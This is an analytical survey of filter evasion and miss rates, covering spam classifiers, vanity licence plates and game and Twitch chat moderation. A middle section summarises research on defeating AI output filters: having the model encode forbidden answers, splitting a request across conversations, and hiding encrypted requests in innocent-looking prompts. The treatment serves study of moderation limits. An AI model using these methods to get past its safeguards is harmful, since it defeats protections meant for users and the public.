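*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a classifier and a spammer, in which each change to a message reduces the spammer's payoff. The classifier, called naive Bayes, gives each word a positive score if it is more common in spam and a negative score if it is more common in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer looks for the changes that get the message through with the smallest loss of payoff, and makes them only if that loss is less than the message is worth. If a message is 5 points over the threshold and each harmless-looking word subtracts 1.5, adding four such words is enough.

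The test used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter to account for such tricks. For each message, it estimates how likely a spammer would be to produce that message by disguising another one. The filter missed 93 messages with added words and 164 with synonyms, and it blocked at most one legitimate message.

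These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and methods, and that the spammer doesn't realise the filter has changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the contest never stabilised. Spammers overused harmless-looking words until the filter began treating them as signs of spam, then stopped using them until the filter treated them as harmless again.

Real spammers rarely know a filter's word scores. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much a spammer could learn just by sending test messages and seeing which ones get through. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and wants a disguised message that differs from the ideal sales pitch by as few words as possible.

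Lowd and Meek's method starts from a message that passes the filter and moves it towards the ideal pitch. At each step it undoes one of the changes that separate the message from the pitch, or replaces two of them with one, and keeps the result if the message still passes. They proved that this works against any linear classifier, meaning one that adds up word scores as naive Bayes does. The final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to pass. The number of test messages grows only polynomially with the number of words, so the search doesn't have to try every combination.

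They tried the method on two filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. Both filters were strict, blocking 10% of legitimate mail, a hundred times the false alarm rate in the example above. The table gives the medians for successful searches.

| Filter | Words the spammer could use | Words changed | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
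| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 |

No disguise needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes. The medians leave out the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and the 27.6% against maximum entropy, another way of setting the word scores, in which the search could not start because swapping words in the body of the message revealed no word that affected the verdict. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually get around this by trying another pair of messages.

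Ten thousand test messages would be a lot for one person to type, but 10,000 users could send one each. They would have to share their results, because each test depends on the outcome of earlier ones. Without sharing results, even a large number of users would gain nothing from the method.

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to a broader family of filters, again with a polynomial number of queries, and shows that the evader doesn't need to reconstruct the filter's boundary. But some filters do resist evasion, such as one Lowd and Meek describe that passes only two messages. A spammer who knows the less useful message can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search. Such a filter is in effect an allowlist with two entries, and it would block almost all legitimate mail.

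### Impossibility arguments for AI output

Filters on AI models often try to judge meaning, for example whether an answer explains how to commit a crime. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no output filter can do this reliably. Their main theorem has three premises:

1. A forbidden text is still forbidden in coded form if the recipient can decode it.
2. The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
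3. The filter doesn't know which codes the user knows.

For any forbidden text and an output that the filter would allow, such as a weather report, some code turns the text into that output. The user might know the code, so by the first premise the filter has to treat the weather report as forbidden. The same argument applies to every other output, so a consistent filter must allow everything or nothing.

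The argument's weak point is the step from "the user might know the code" to "the filter must block the message". A user could design a code that turns a particular set of instructions into a weather report only if they already had the instructions. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a code that works without advance knowledge of the answer, such as encryption. Encrypted text normally looks like gibberish, so a filter could refuse gibberish, though this would cause some false alarms. It would not stop codes that produce ordinary-looking sentences.

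Glukhov and colleagues also describe a way around filters that check each answer separately. A user can request harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. In the extreme case, a model restricted to two permitted answers could still reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 requests. The researchers concede that a user who splits up a task must know how the pieces fit together, which may be the hard part.

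For programs written by AI, they appeal to Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is permissible. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. The theorem also allows for a cautious filter that refuses every program it cannot verify, including many harmless ones.

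Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to hide a forbidden request inside an innocent-looking prompt. The argument relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In one version, the solver must square a number again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. The proof goes roughly like this:

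1. The attacker encrypts the request with a key that is the solution to a time-lock puzzle.
2. A language model normally makes random choices as it picks each word. The attacker generates an innocent-looking prompt in this way, but uses the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of the random choices.
3. A specially constructed target model works out those choices from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

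A filter that runs much faster than the target model cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. Ball and colleagues consider a fast filter the realistic case, because an operator with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use it instead of the model.

A similar construction hides harmful content in a model's output, and this time even a filter that runs for longer than the model cannot detect it. But the theorem applies only where harm is hard to judge. Ball and colleagues write that output filters are "trivial to construct" when it is easy to determine whether an output is harmful, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good filter for slurs that any reader would recognise.

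Ball and colleagues admit that their target model may behave in a contrived way, but they point out that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The proofs are a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop a determined expert or a model trying to evade it.

These results don't estimate how often ordinary users will succeed, since a filter counts as imperfect whether it misses one attempt in a billion or half of them. Few people will construct a time-lock puzzle to get a chatbot to write an insult. Ordinary people could more easily use the method of Glukhov and colleagues, which only requires asking the model to encode its answer. In 2023 models often made mistakes when following such instructions, but they have improved greatly since, which makes the second premise more realistic.

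### Variants have to be understood

Evaders can nearly always get something past a filter, but the disguise may lose them readers. Someone who wants to post an insult in public, for example, faces this tradeoff when choosing how heavily to disguise it.

| Disguise | Chance of passing | Readers who understand | Chance that it passes and a given reader understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100% | 1% |
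| Light | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| Medium | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Heavy | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |

The medium disguise works best. A test that counted only whether strings got through would give the heavy disguise a miss rate of 95%, even though only one reader in ten would understand it. Experiments with text classifiers have measured this trade-off for real disguises. Two friends who have agreed on a code understand every message, which makes the third column 100% in every row, so the heaviest disguise works best for them and succeeds 95% of the time.

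The spammer modeled by Dalvi and colleagues faces the same constraint, and stops altering an email before the changes make it useless for selling the product. Disguising words can also make spam easier to detect. Hayes cites the programmer Paul Graham's argument that few legitimate correspondents put 1s and @s in the middle of words, so a filter can learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of spam. Hayes's own filter sent nearly all the Viagra messages to the junk folder, however the word was spelled.

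The need to be understood limits disguised spellings most in public insults, because the target and bystanders have to recognise the word without explanation. It also limits them in hashtags and other searchable labels. People find a tag by typing it, so a misspelled tag misses everyone who searches for the correct spelling, and competing misspellings divide the audience further.

Twitter accidentally removed this obstacle in 2020. Its anti-pornography filter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, out of the trending topics. Misspellings such as #cummnings trended instead, according to a Guardian report quoted in Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*. The filter also affected suggested hashtags, so users who started typing the correct name were offered a misspelling. This let them use the same variants without agreeing on them first.

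A community can also evade a filter by learning a code. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, told Vice that abusive users had adopted brand names such as "Googles" and "Skypes" for the groups they targeted. Platforms are especially reluctant to block these words because nearly everyone who uses them means the brand. Readers have to learn the hidden meaning, so the code starts with a small audience, but if the filter never changes, that audience can grow without making the code any less likely to pass.

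Someone who privately asks a chatbot for forbidden information is in much the same position as the two friends. The user chooses the code and decodes the answer, and no one else needs to be able to read it. However, a few encoding errors could ruin a long set of instructions. A user who wants the chatbot to write abuse for public display can also decode the answer before posting it, but strangers must be able to read the posted version, and it may have to pass the platform's own filter.

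## Administrative records: vanity license plates

Every American state sells vanity plates, on which drivers choose the characters, and journalists can often obtain lists of the requests that an agency refused. Unlike a chat message, a plate must be unique within its state, so a driver who sees a successful variant can copy the idea but has to change the characters. Every plate that an agency wrongly approves is therefore a different variant.

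### From the stored list to the recall

Most states screen requests in roughly this order:

1. The agency compares the request with a stored list of forbidden strings.
2. Employees review what the list lets through, often with the help of a slang dictionary.
3. If an offensive plate reaches the road anyway, someone may complain.
4. The agency reviews the plate again and may recall it.
5. Staff add the refused or recalled string to the list.

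Colorado's two-step check covers the first two steps. New York's version is unusually well documented because WNYC, a public radio station, obtained four years of records and described them in *FUNLOVIN, DURTY and ALLSWAG* (2015). The state's list, called the Red Guide, had about 1,700 entries, a tiny fraction of the trillions of strings that fit on an eight-character plate. According to WNYC, 33 entries were variations on the word "fornicate". Others included IAMDRUNK, GAYPRIDE and JAYLENO.

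Requests that passed the Red Guide went to the Custom Plates Unit, whose reviewers had instructions to look up unclear ones on Google or the user-written slang site Urban Dictionary. They had to work out, for example, that ALTF4 is the keyboard shortcut for closing a window and that 2QPLUS2Q adds up to 4Q.

The records contain applications from October 2010 to September 2014. UBC-MDS, a student project at the University of British Columbia, counted 131,990 accepted plates and 1,646 that had passed the Red Guide but that human reviewers then refused. The reviewers therefore refused 1.2% of the applications that reached them.

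The data leave out the requests that the Red Guide blocked, so that percentage isn't its miss rate. If the Red Guide blocked 5,000 violating requests, it missed at least 25% of all violating requests. If it blocked only 500, it missed at least 77%. Both figures assume that all 1,646 refusals were justified and concerned offensive content, which isn't quite true. Reviewers also refused plates that police would struggle to read. They refused MJ0LLNIR, apparently because it had a zero instead of an O, though another driver got MJOLLNIR, the name of Thor's hammer.

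The students suggested adding a classifier between the list and the reviewers. They trained one on pairs of adjacent characters, and it classified about 74% of plates correctly on a test set with nearly equal numbers of accepted and refused plates. In reality, accepted plates outnumber refused ones by 80 to 1. A classifier that wrongly flagged 10% of acceptable plates would have blocked about 13,000 of them, eight times as many as the reviewers refused. The pair most predictive of refusal was 88, which is a neo-Nazi code but also a common birth year.

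Tennessee relies more on people. A team of five evaluates 80 to 100 applications a day, according to the state Supreme Court's opinion in *Leah Gilliam v. David Gerregano* (Campbell, 2025). They consult Urban Dictionary and an "Objectionable Table" of several thousand strings, and pass doubtful requests to their superiors. In Texas, staff compile a list of suspect requests each business day and three levels of management review it, according to KPRC 2's *Why does personalized plate get rejected?* (2013). They read each plate from left to right and right to left. The system then permanently blocks refused strings.

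### What a refusal counts

Illinois received 55,690 vanity plate requests in 2025 and denied more than 550, or about 1% (Wells, 2025, *Illinois Secretary of State Releases 2025 List of Rejected Vanity License Plates*). Alexi Giannoulias, the Secretary of State, said the reviewers "catch it all".

The number of denials can't confirm that, because an offensive plate that reviewers miss counts as an approval. Illinois would have about 550 denials whether its reviewers missed no offensive plates or missed another 550, a miss rate of 50%.

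The published totals are also hard to compare.

| State and period | Requests | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2010–2014 | 133,636 (after the list check) | 1,646 | 1.2% |
| Texas, 2021 | over 85,000 | nearly 9,000 | about 10% |
| Illinois, 2022 | 54,236 | 383 | 0.7% |
| Illinois, 2024 | 60,537 | 335 | 0.6% |
| New Hampshire, 2024 | 26,441 | 342 | 1.3% |
| Illinois, 2025 | 55,690 | over 550 | 1.0% |

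The earlier Illinois figures come from the Illinois Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Giannoulias reveals rejected vanity plates in 2022* (2023) and CBS News (2025). Between 2024 and 2025, requests fell by 8% while denials rose by more than 60%. Drivers may have requested cruder plates, or reviewers may have become stricter, but an increase in requests can't explain the rise in denials.

Illinois' count of 550 denied plates probably leaves out most of the attempts that its stored list blocks. Applicants can check a plate's availability online before they apply, and those who try a listed string presumably give up or change it without being counted. The list had 8,558 entries by the end of 2025. The state added 543 of them that year, according to NPR Illinois' *'IBPOOPN' and 'ICUP' among 550 license plates rejected* (2025), so nearly every denial involved a string that was not yet listed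 and that a person presumably caught.

Texas shows how much the rules affect refusals. The state refused nearly 9,000 of more than 85,000 requests in 2021, according to Caller-Times' *Nearly 9,000 Texas personalized license plates were rejected in 2021* (2022). KPRC 2's *‘U SMOKED’ to ‘Y U UGLY’* (2026) reports 1,951 refusals in 2025, which was 390 fewer than the year before. Refusals fell by more than three quarters between 2021 and 2025.

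At least part of this fall probably came from Texas loosening its rules on inoffensive plates. The criteria in KPRC 2's *See the hilarious, horrifying and downright distasteful vanity plates* (2022) barred any reference to race, ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation, "whether the reference is derogatory or not". Texas refused a Houston woman or girl the plate HTX GRL on those grounds. The criteria in FOX 26 Houston's *2025 rejected personalized license plates in Texas* (2026) bar only derogatory references. Many of the 2025 refusals still had little to do with obscenity, since 349 of the 1,951 contained the letters DV, which Texas reserves for disabled veterans.

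Without the number of requests for 2025, we can't calculate the share that Texas refused. Totals are also a poor basis for comparing states. Maryland refused 3,764 plates in 2025, according to WTOP (2026), while Florida, with several times as many people, refused just over 100, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *These Florida license plates were rejected in 2025* (2025). Maryland's total includes plain numbers such as 197, and one of the reasons for refusal is that a plate is already in use.

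### New slang

In June 2024, a woman's joke about a sex act in a street interview went viral, and "Hawk Tuah", the sound she made, became a meme. In July and August, New Hampshire received and refused 13 variations of it, according to the Concord Monitor (2025). On 10 July alone, drivers from four different towns asked for HWKTUA, HWKTU, HWK2R and HAWKTUH.

No list compiled before June would have included these strings, because they didn't mean anything offensive yet. Adding each one to the list after its refusal would not have stopped the next, since all four are different. A partial match on HWK would have caught three and missed HAWKTUH. It would also have blocked HWKEYES, which a fan of the Iowa Hawkeyes might want. A partial match on HAWK would have caught only HAWKTUH, and would also have blocked plates with the name Hawkins.

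New Hampshire's reviewers did better than a list could, recognising all 13 variants. The committee has seven employees of different ages and backgrounds, one of whom speaks Spanish. But the 13 are on record only because someone recognised them, and a variant that nobody understood would have been approved. Reviewers may also not know new slang, and a slang dictionary helps only after someone has added the term. Giannoulias had to look up GYATT, an exclamation about someone's figure, after an Illinois driver requested it in 2024.

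The meme also shows how an idea can spread even when people can't copy it exactly. Illinois refused HOKTUAH the same year, and Texas refused H4WKTUA. The drivers probably came up with these spellings independently, since they all had the same phrase in mind and about seven characters to fit it into.

### Maine without a filter

Until 2015, Maine could refuse plates with "obscene, contemptuous, profane or prejudicial" messages. The legislature then removed that power, according to the Maine Secretary of State's *Secretary Bellows releases draft rule regarding obscene license plates* (2022). Drivers could then choose almost any message, though the state could still refuse duplicates, false claims of an official connection, and messages that might lead to violence or other unlawful activity.

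Some of them took advantage of this. *Mainers are fighting for their right to keep vulgar license plates* (Sharp, 2023) describes plates that combined the F-word, spelled out or abbreviated, with "snow", "haters" or "ALS", the disease. By 2021 the office of Shenna Bellows, Maine's Secretary of State, was getting angry calls every week. In *Testimony In Support by Shenna Bellows, Secretary of State*, she told legislators that at least 421 of 119,169 vanity plates, or 0.35%, were offensive.

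A law passed that year restored vetting, and the new rules also covered slang, phonetic spellings and mirror images. In 2023 the state recalled 274 of roughly 120,000 plates, or about 0.2%. This count differs from the earlier one partly because they measured different things. Bellows's office got the earlier count by searching its records for common four-letter words, which would miss most disguised spellings. The recall count depended on the new rules and on staff's judgement of each plate.

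This is the closest the plate records come to an experiment in switching a filter off. Even then, the state found only a few plates in a thousand offensive enough to take back. When so few people want something forbidden, a filter can miss a large share of violating requests and offensive plates will still be rare on the road.

The 0.2% figure, though, probably understates the share of drivers who would request an offensive plate if they could. The 120,000 plates include many that Maine issued before 2015, under the stricter rules. If only a third were newer, and all 274 recalled plates were among them, the share for the newer plates would be about 0.7%. Each plate must also be unique, which lowers the count because only one driver can have the most obvious spelling of a word. Some drivers may not have known that the rules had changed, and others may not have wanted to pay for a plate that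 would offend their neighbours.

The 0.2% doesn't measure evasion either. Most of these plates broke no rule when Maine issued them, so they were not screening failures. There is also no count from before 2015 to compare them with. Bellows said that offensive plates had become more common, which seems likely, but the size of the increase is unknown.

### Plates that got through

States with full screening also issue plates they later regret. In Tennessee, Campbell called the review process "far from perfect" and listed six plates that staff should have refused under their own criteria, including BUTNKD, BIGSEXI and 69PONY. The department generally refuses any plate containing 69 unless the number refers to the car's model year.

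The plate at issue in that case was another apparent exception to the rule on 69. Leah Gilliam applied for 69PWNDU in 2010, explaining that PWND was a video gaming term meaning "dominated" and that the whole string was her phone number. The state approved it, and she drove with the plate for about a decade without the department receiving any complaints. In 2021 someone texted a department official's personal phone about it, and the department revoked the plate for referring to sexual domination.

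Other misses came to light in similar ways:

- In California, NOT SEE, which sounds like "Nazi", reached the road and stayed there until people complained, according to IBTimes UK's *Sneaky vanity car licence plates drive California officials BNKRZ*. The state had three reviewers for about 100,000 applications a year.
- New Hampshire recalled a racist plate in 2024 after complaints.
- Florida allowed two plates in 2025 and then recalled them.
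- In Texas, a district attorney had HANG EM for 35 years. The state reviewed it only because another driver, who was appealing the loss of his own plate, asked why a prosecutor could have that one, according to ABA Journal's *Texas DMV cancels DA's 'Hang Em' license plates*.
- Also in Texas, 370H55V, an insult when read upside down, spent three years on a Lamborghini, MotorBiscuit reports.

Texas approved about 1,000 plates a week and revoked only 12 in a year, a spokesman told The Texas Tribune in *Texas revoked a Fort Worth man's anti-Trump license plate* (2020). Texas had about 120,000 personalised plates in 2019, almost the same number as Maine, which recalled 274. But Maine was clearing a backlog of several years, and its new rule required staff to review existing plates. In the Texas cases whose origin is known, the state reviewed a plate again only after someone objected. Texas's count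 therefore depends as much on whether other drivers complained as on how well reviewers screened applications, and the 96% difference between the two states doesn't measure the share of offensive plates that screening stops.

Complaints also give a biased sample of the plates that screening misses. A plate that every passer-by understands will probably draw a complaint within months, while one that only one reader in ten understands may stay on the road for decades. Recall records are therefore likely to be least complete for the best-disguised plates.

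### Disputed verdicts

Some recalls may be mistakes. In December 2024 a campaign group posted a photograph of a Tesla Cybertruck in California with the plate LOLOCT7, apparently mocking the victims of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The state apologised for the plate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DMV apologizes for license plate that mocks Oct. 7 attack on Israel* (2024). Newser's *California DMV Taking Some Heat Over a License Plate* reports a different explanation from the owner's son, who said that "Lolo" is Tagalog for grandfather, CT stood for Cybertruck, and 7 referred to the owner's seven children. If he was right, the reviewers had correctly approved the plate and the recall was a mistake.

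A Maine vegan lost the plate LUVTOFU because of the same problem. Officials thought it could be read as "love to" followed by an obscenity. His car had several tofu stickers. Texas refused the similar LVTOFU. A plate has no room for the spaces or surrounding words that would settle the meaning, and Texas doesn't consider what the applicant meant. Colorado did consider explanations and approved two offensive plates as a result, so either policy leads to errors.

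Relying on slang dictionaries introduces further errors. In 2013, New York refused SKRILLEX, the name of a popular electronic musician. WNYC suggests that the reviewers had consulted Urban Dictionary, where a joke entry taken from a satirical news site defined the word as Latin for "Homosexual Satan Wasp".

Appeals reveal only a few wrongful refusals because most people can pick another plate. New Hampshire had 16 appeals from 342 refusals in 2024, and six of those appeals ended with an approved plate after revisions. In Maine, 13 drivers had appealed by March 2023, and the state had rejected every appeal it had decided.

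The same agency can make conflicting decisions about a plate. Texas approved JAIL 45, a reference to Donald Trump, and revoked it as derogatory within a month of the owner putting it on his car. In 2026 it approved I ♥ YAOI, a reference to a genre of Japanese comics about romance between men, declared it indecent after a complaint, and then restored it, according to Gay Express' *Texas Femboy Wins Back “I Heart Yaoi” Licence Plate After DMV Drama* (2026). The original approval of that plate was a miss only if one accepts the second decision.

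Courts have objected to standards that leave so much to the reviewer. Rhode Island issued the plate FKGAS, then demanded it back because the state banned plates that might be "offensive to good taste and decency", although it had also issued FKS and FCCING. A federal judge ruled against the state in 2020, and another ruled against similar wording in California the same year. New Hampshire lost a case over COPSLIE in 2014 and now lists prohibited subjects, such as violence and drug culture, which an outside auditor could apply more consistently than a standard of taste.

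In Gilliam's case in 2025, Tennessee's Supreme Court held instead that the characters on a vanity plate are the government's own speech, so the constitutional ban on discriminating between viewpoints doesn't apply. Campbell acknowledged that most courts to consider the question since 2015 had disagreed. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Gilliam's appeal that December (Vadum, 2025, *Supreme Court won't hear free speech case over vanity plate*), so the law still differs between states.

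### The missing miss rate

Misses recur in state after state, although the lists differ greatly in length and the number of reviewers ranges from three to seven. But no state appears to publish a miss rate, and without yearly figures we cannot tell whether evasion rises with exposure. Most of these filters are also not fixed, because each refusal adds to the list.

Some existing records are becoming harder to get. Virginia stopped keeping a list of refused plates in 2021. MuckRock's *Texas* reports that the state agency warned of extensive costs when someone requested its complaints about plates. Those complaints would at least have shown how often the public reports a plate.

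A state could estimate its miss rate cheaply by having independent reviewers check a random sample of approved plates. Illinois approved about 55,140 requests in 2025. If a check of 2,000 of them found 20 violations, that would imply about 550 misses among all the approved plates. Assuming all 550 denials were justified, the state's human reviewers would have a miss rate of about 50%. If the check found only two violations, the estimate would be 55 misses and a miss rate of 9%, though with so few violations found, the true rate could be between about 1% and 27%. To find out whether the rate was rising, the state would have to repeat the check each year with the same written criteria.

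## Audits and designers' accounts: usernames and chat in games and streaming

A player can retype a rejected username or chat message within seconds, while a driver whose plate request fails has to apply again. The player also usually sees at once whether the new version got through. Outside researchers can test these filters the same way instead of waiting for complaints.

### Plain terms as usernames

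In 2023 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that tracks antisemitism and extremism, tried to register 34 offensive terms as usernames in two popular shooting games. According to the ADL's *Hateful Usernames in Online Multiplayer Games*, Call of Duty: Warzone accepted 52% of them, or about 18. In Fortnite, 82% were either available or "already in use", and the game explicitly refused the other six or so. The ADL took "already in use" to mean that somebody had once registered the name. But a game could show the same message for names that the company had reserved to keep players from taking them, so 82% is an upper limit on the share of terms that Fortnite failed to block.

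The researchers typed each term in its ordinary spelling, so they mostly measured gaps in the blocklists. Players can use an unlisted word without disguising it. The gaps included a recent insult from misogynist forums and "DayofRope", a white supremacist reference made up of three harmless words. As with the "Hawk Tuah" plates, someone has to know the phrase before they can add it to a list.

The 52% is also a share of terms, not of attempts. If 95% of the players who want an offensive name typed a term that Warzone blocks and 5% typed one that it accepts, the filter would miss 5% of attempts. If the proportions were reversed, it would miss 95%.

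The ADL also searched existing usernames in five games for about 30 terms, using a website that compiles players' statistics. One Call of Duty player was called HeilHitler. Overwatch 2 had by far the fewest hits. The ADL implies at one point that the game had none, but also shows an Overwatch 2 player whose name contained "ree", a taunt aimed at autistic people.

Overwatch 2 may have a better filter, as the ADL suggests. But it was also the newest of the five games, released in 2022, so players had probably made fewer attempts to get offensive names past its filter. Some hits may be false alarms, because the ADL counted any name that contained a listed term, and the listed term "ree" also occurs in "Freeman" and "GreenTea".

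### Two million messages on Roblox

Chat is harder to filter than usernames because the meaning of a message often depends on the messages around it. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) studied Roblox, a gaming platform with about 144 million daily users, many of them children. They recorded 336 hours of video of public chat in four popular games during 2024 and 2025, then transcribed it with software. In a sample they also transcribed by hand, the software recovered about 92% of the messages.

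They collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox replaces blocked text with # signs before other players see it. It had masked all or part of 88,273 messages, about 4.3% of the total. The share ranged from 3.0% in Adopt Me! to 6.3% in Berry Avenue, a role-playing game.

To find violations that Roblox had let through, Kaushik and Hasan divided the chat into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines each. Two people labelled a random sample of 2,000. They excluded 33 that were not in English and judged 287 unsafe and 1,680 safe. The researchers used these labels to test several language models and chose OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to label the full collection.

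On the sample, the model found 71% of the unsafe conversations (its recall), but only 31% of the conversations it flagged were unsafe (its precision). It correctly flagged about 205 conversations, missed 82 and wrongly flagged about 440. These percentages measure the labelling model, not Roblox's own filter.

The researchers then kept only the conversations that the model had labeled "absolutely unsafe" and read some from each category. Of the 440 they judged, 322 (73%) were unsafe. These included grooming, harassment, threats and requests for personal information. The model did worst on sexual content, with 39 correct flags and 41 wrong ones. Its instructions may partly explain this, since they listed talking about "gay, lesbian, or any kind of sexuality" as an example of unsafe content.

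The recordings contain both blocked and permitted messages, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate. The # signs hide the original words, so the researchers could not tell how many masks were justified. The labels also apply to whole conversations, and each might contain one violating message or thirty.

Estimates of the miss rate vary widely with the assumptions. If the labelled sample is typical, about 5,700 of the conversations were unsafe. If each of those contained one violating message and every mask was justified, the miss rate would be 5,700 / (5,700 + 88,273), or about 6%. It would be about 56% if each contained ten violating messages and only half the masks were justified.

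The study also can't show whether evasion rises with exposure, because Kaushik and Hasan combined recordings from different times without comparing earlier and later ones, and the filter was changing. Roblox (2025) describes a classifier for personal information that the company introduced in late 2024, and notes that users "continuously find new ways to bypass filters". Kaushik and Hasan plausibly conclude that users will respond to any improvement in moderation with new tactics, but they did not compare users' behaviour before and after one.

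Roblox reports 98% recall for its personal-information classifier on English text. The classifier would therefore miss 2% of the examples that the company labelled as personal information, but this figure leaves out any disguise that the labellers failed to recognise. According to Roblox (2026), the filter now sends messages to much larger models when its small, fast ones are uncertain. Roblox has also released a newer version of the personal-information classifier that takes the surrounding conversation into account.

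PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox launches AI-powered chat system that automatically rephrases inappropriate messages* reports that, according to Roblox, its latest changes have cut undetected attempts to share personal information by a factor of 20. That could mean a fall in the miss rate from 40% to 2%, or from 2% to 0.1%.

Figures for English are also a poor guide to other languages. *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Roblox still had no effective tools for moderating Arabic chat and had switched chat off entirely in the United Arab Emirates.

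### Trying again after a refusal

Kaushik and Hasan also read 12,612 messages to study how 94 users tried to evade the filter. They chose these users from those with at least seven masked messages, and stopped when further users revealed no new kind of evasion. Many users responded to a mask by trying again in one of these ways:

- splitting the content across several messages, which was the most common method
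- rewording the sentence or writing the same information in another form
- misspelling the blocked word
- using an abbreviation or code word
- replacing letters with similar-looking digits or symbols
- testing one version after another to see what would pass.

Normalisation can undo many of the lookalike characters, but not the splitting of text across messages, because a filter that judges each message separately may find nothing objectionable in any of the pieces. Kaushik and Hasan recommend judging whole conversations, but acknowledge that this may cost too much for millions of users. They suggest starting with users whose messages the filter has already blocked repeatedly.

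The # signs help people who want to evade Roblox's filter, because a player can often see which words it blocked and change only those. The spammer in Lowd and Meek's experiments, by contrast, learned only whether a whole message had passed.

Persistence can also make the share of people who succeed much higher than the share of messages that pass. If each attempt has a 30% chance of passing and a user is willing to try five times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

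These 94 users can't show how common evasion is, because the researchers chose only users the filter had caught repeatedly. A player who used a successful code from the start would have had no masked messages, and so could not have been chosen. Among all users, a small minority sent most of the masked messages. If the same is true of all attempts to send prohibited messages, a few persistent newcomers could expose other players to more of them than thousands of ordinary players do.

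### Testing Twitch's AutoMod

An auditor can avoid much of the labelling problem by sending messages that people have already labelled. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* to test AutoMod, a machine-learning tool that filters live chat on the streaming site Twitch. They set up channels that only they could see. One automated account sent messages, a second recorded those that appeared, and a third received notices of those that AutoMod held back.

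Auditors tested AutoMod on over 107,000 comments from four research collections, with its discrimination filters at their strictest setting. "Implicit" hate relies on stereotypes and insinuation instead of slurs.

| Collection | Hateful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 81% | 9% |
| Messages that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers | 59% | 41% |
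| Implicit hate written by AI, with harmless AI-written text | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit hate from Twitter, with harmless posts | 94% | 3% |
| All four | 78% | 16% |

AutoMod blocked the largest share of hateful messages in the collection designed to fool classifiers, but only because it blocked so many messages there. It blocked 41% of the hateful messages and 41% of the harmless ones, so it did no better than blocking at random.

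AutoMod relied heavily on slurs and swearwords to detect hateful messages. Shukla and colleagues used a language model to check the hateful messages AutoMod missed and found that about 90% contained no swearwords. They then took 110 missed messages that were offensive but contained no slurs and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for that group, and AutoMod blocked all 110.

This reliance also caused false alarms. Twitch's policy allows some sensitive words when the intent is clearly empowering. Shukla and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write educational or supportive sentences using each of 20 sensitive phrases, none of them slurs. One said that all LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of them at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. The false alarm rate in ordinary chat would be much lower, because most of it contains no such phrases.

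In another test, GPT-4o put 50 sensitive terms into sentences, first in their normal spelling and then altered in six ways. AutoMod blocked every sentence with the normal spelling. It blocked 0% to 42% of the altered versions, depending on the kind of alteration, and 17% on average. It did better on a few notorious slurs, catching every alteration except reversed spelling, which is also hard for people to read.

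The miss rate on these terms was 0% for plain spellings and 83% for altered ones. The overall miss rate would be about 8% if a tenth of users altered the spelling, and about 42% if half did. The ADL's test used only plain spellings, so it could not have revealed this weakness.

Streamers gained little by making AutoMod stricter. On the implicit hate from Twitter, moving from the weakest active setting to the strictest raised the share caught only from 5.3% to 6.4%. A stricter threshold helps only if the classifier scores hateful messages higher than harmless ones, which it apparently failed to do for most hate without slurs.

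AutoMod behaved like a fixed filter during the tests. When Shukla and colleagues sent 100 hateful messages, it blocked 35, and it blocked the same 35 when they resent the messages with harmless ones in between. Copies of a variant that had passed once would therefore pass too.

The 78% is a true miss rate, but only for these collections. Real Twitch users may type more plain slurs, which AutoMod catches easily. Twitch also stopped some messages before they reached AutoMod, and most of those contained slurs. Much of the implicit hate came from collections chosen because the hate in them is hard to detect.

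Twitch kept banning the test accounts, so the researchers had to create about 30. Bans like these make it harder for one person to test a filter thousands of times, but they are less of an obstacle to a large population of users who each make only a few attempts and share the results.

### Filters and the variety of insults

If a filter blocks the usual insults, players may use a wider range of others. Tung's *Analysis of derogative terms usage and toxicity in conversation between players* compared chat from 25 matches of League of Legends, which replaced common swearwords with asterisks, and 25 matches of Dota 2, a similar game without a filter. Players of both games used about the same amount of derogatory language, but League of Legends players used almost twice as many different derogatory terms. Some were respellings, and others were ordinary words or gaming terms used as insults.

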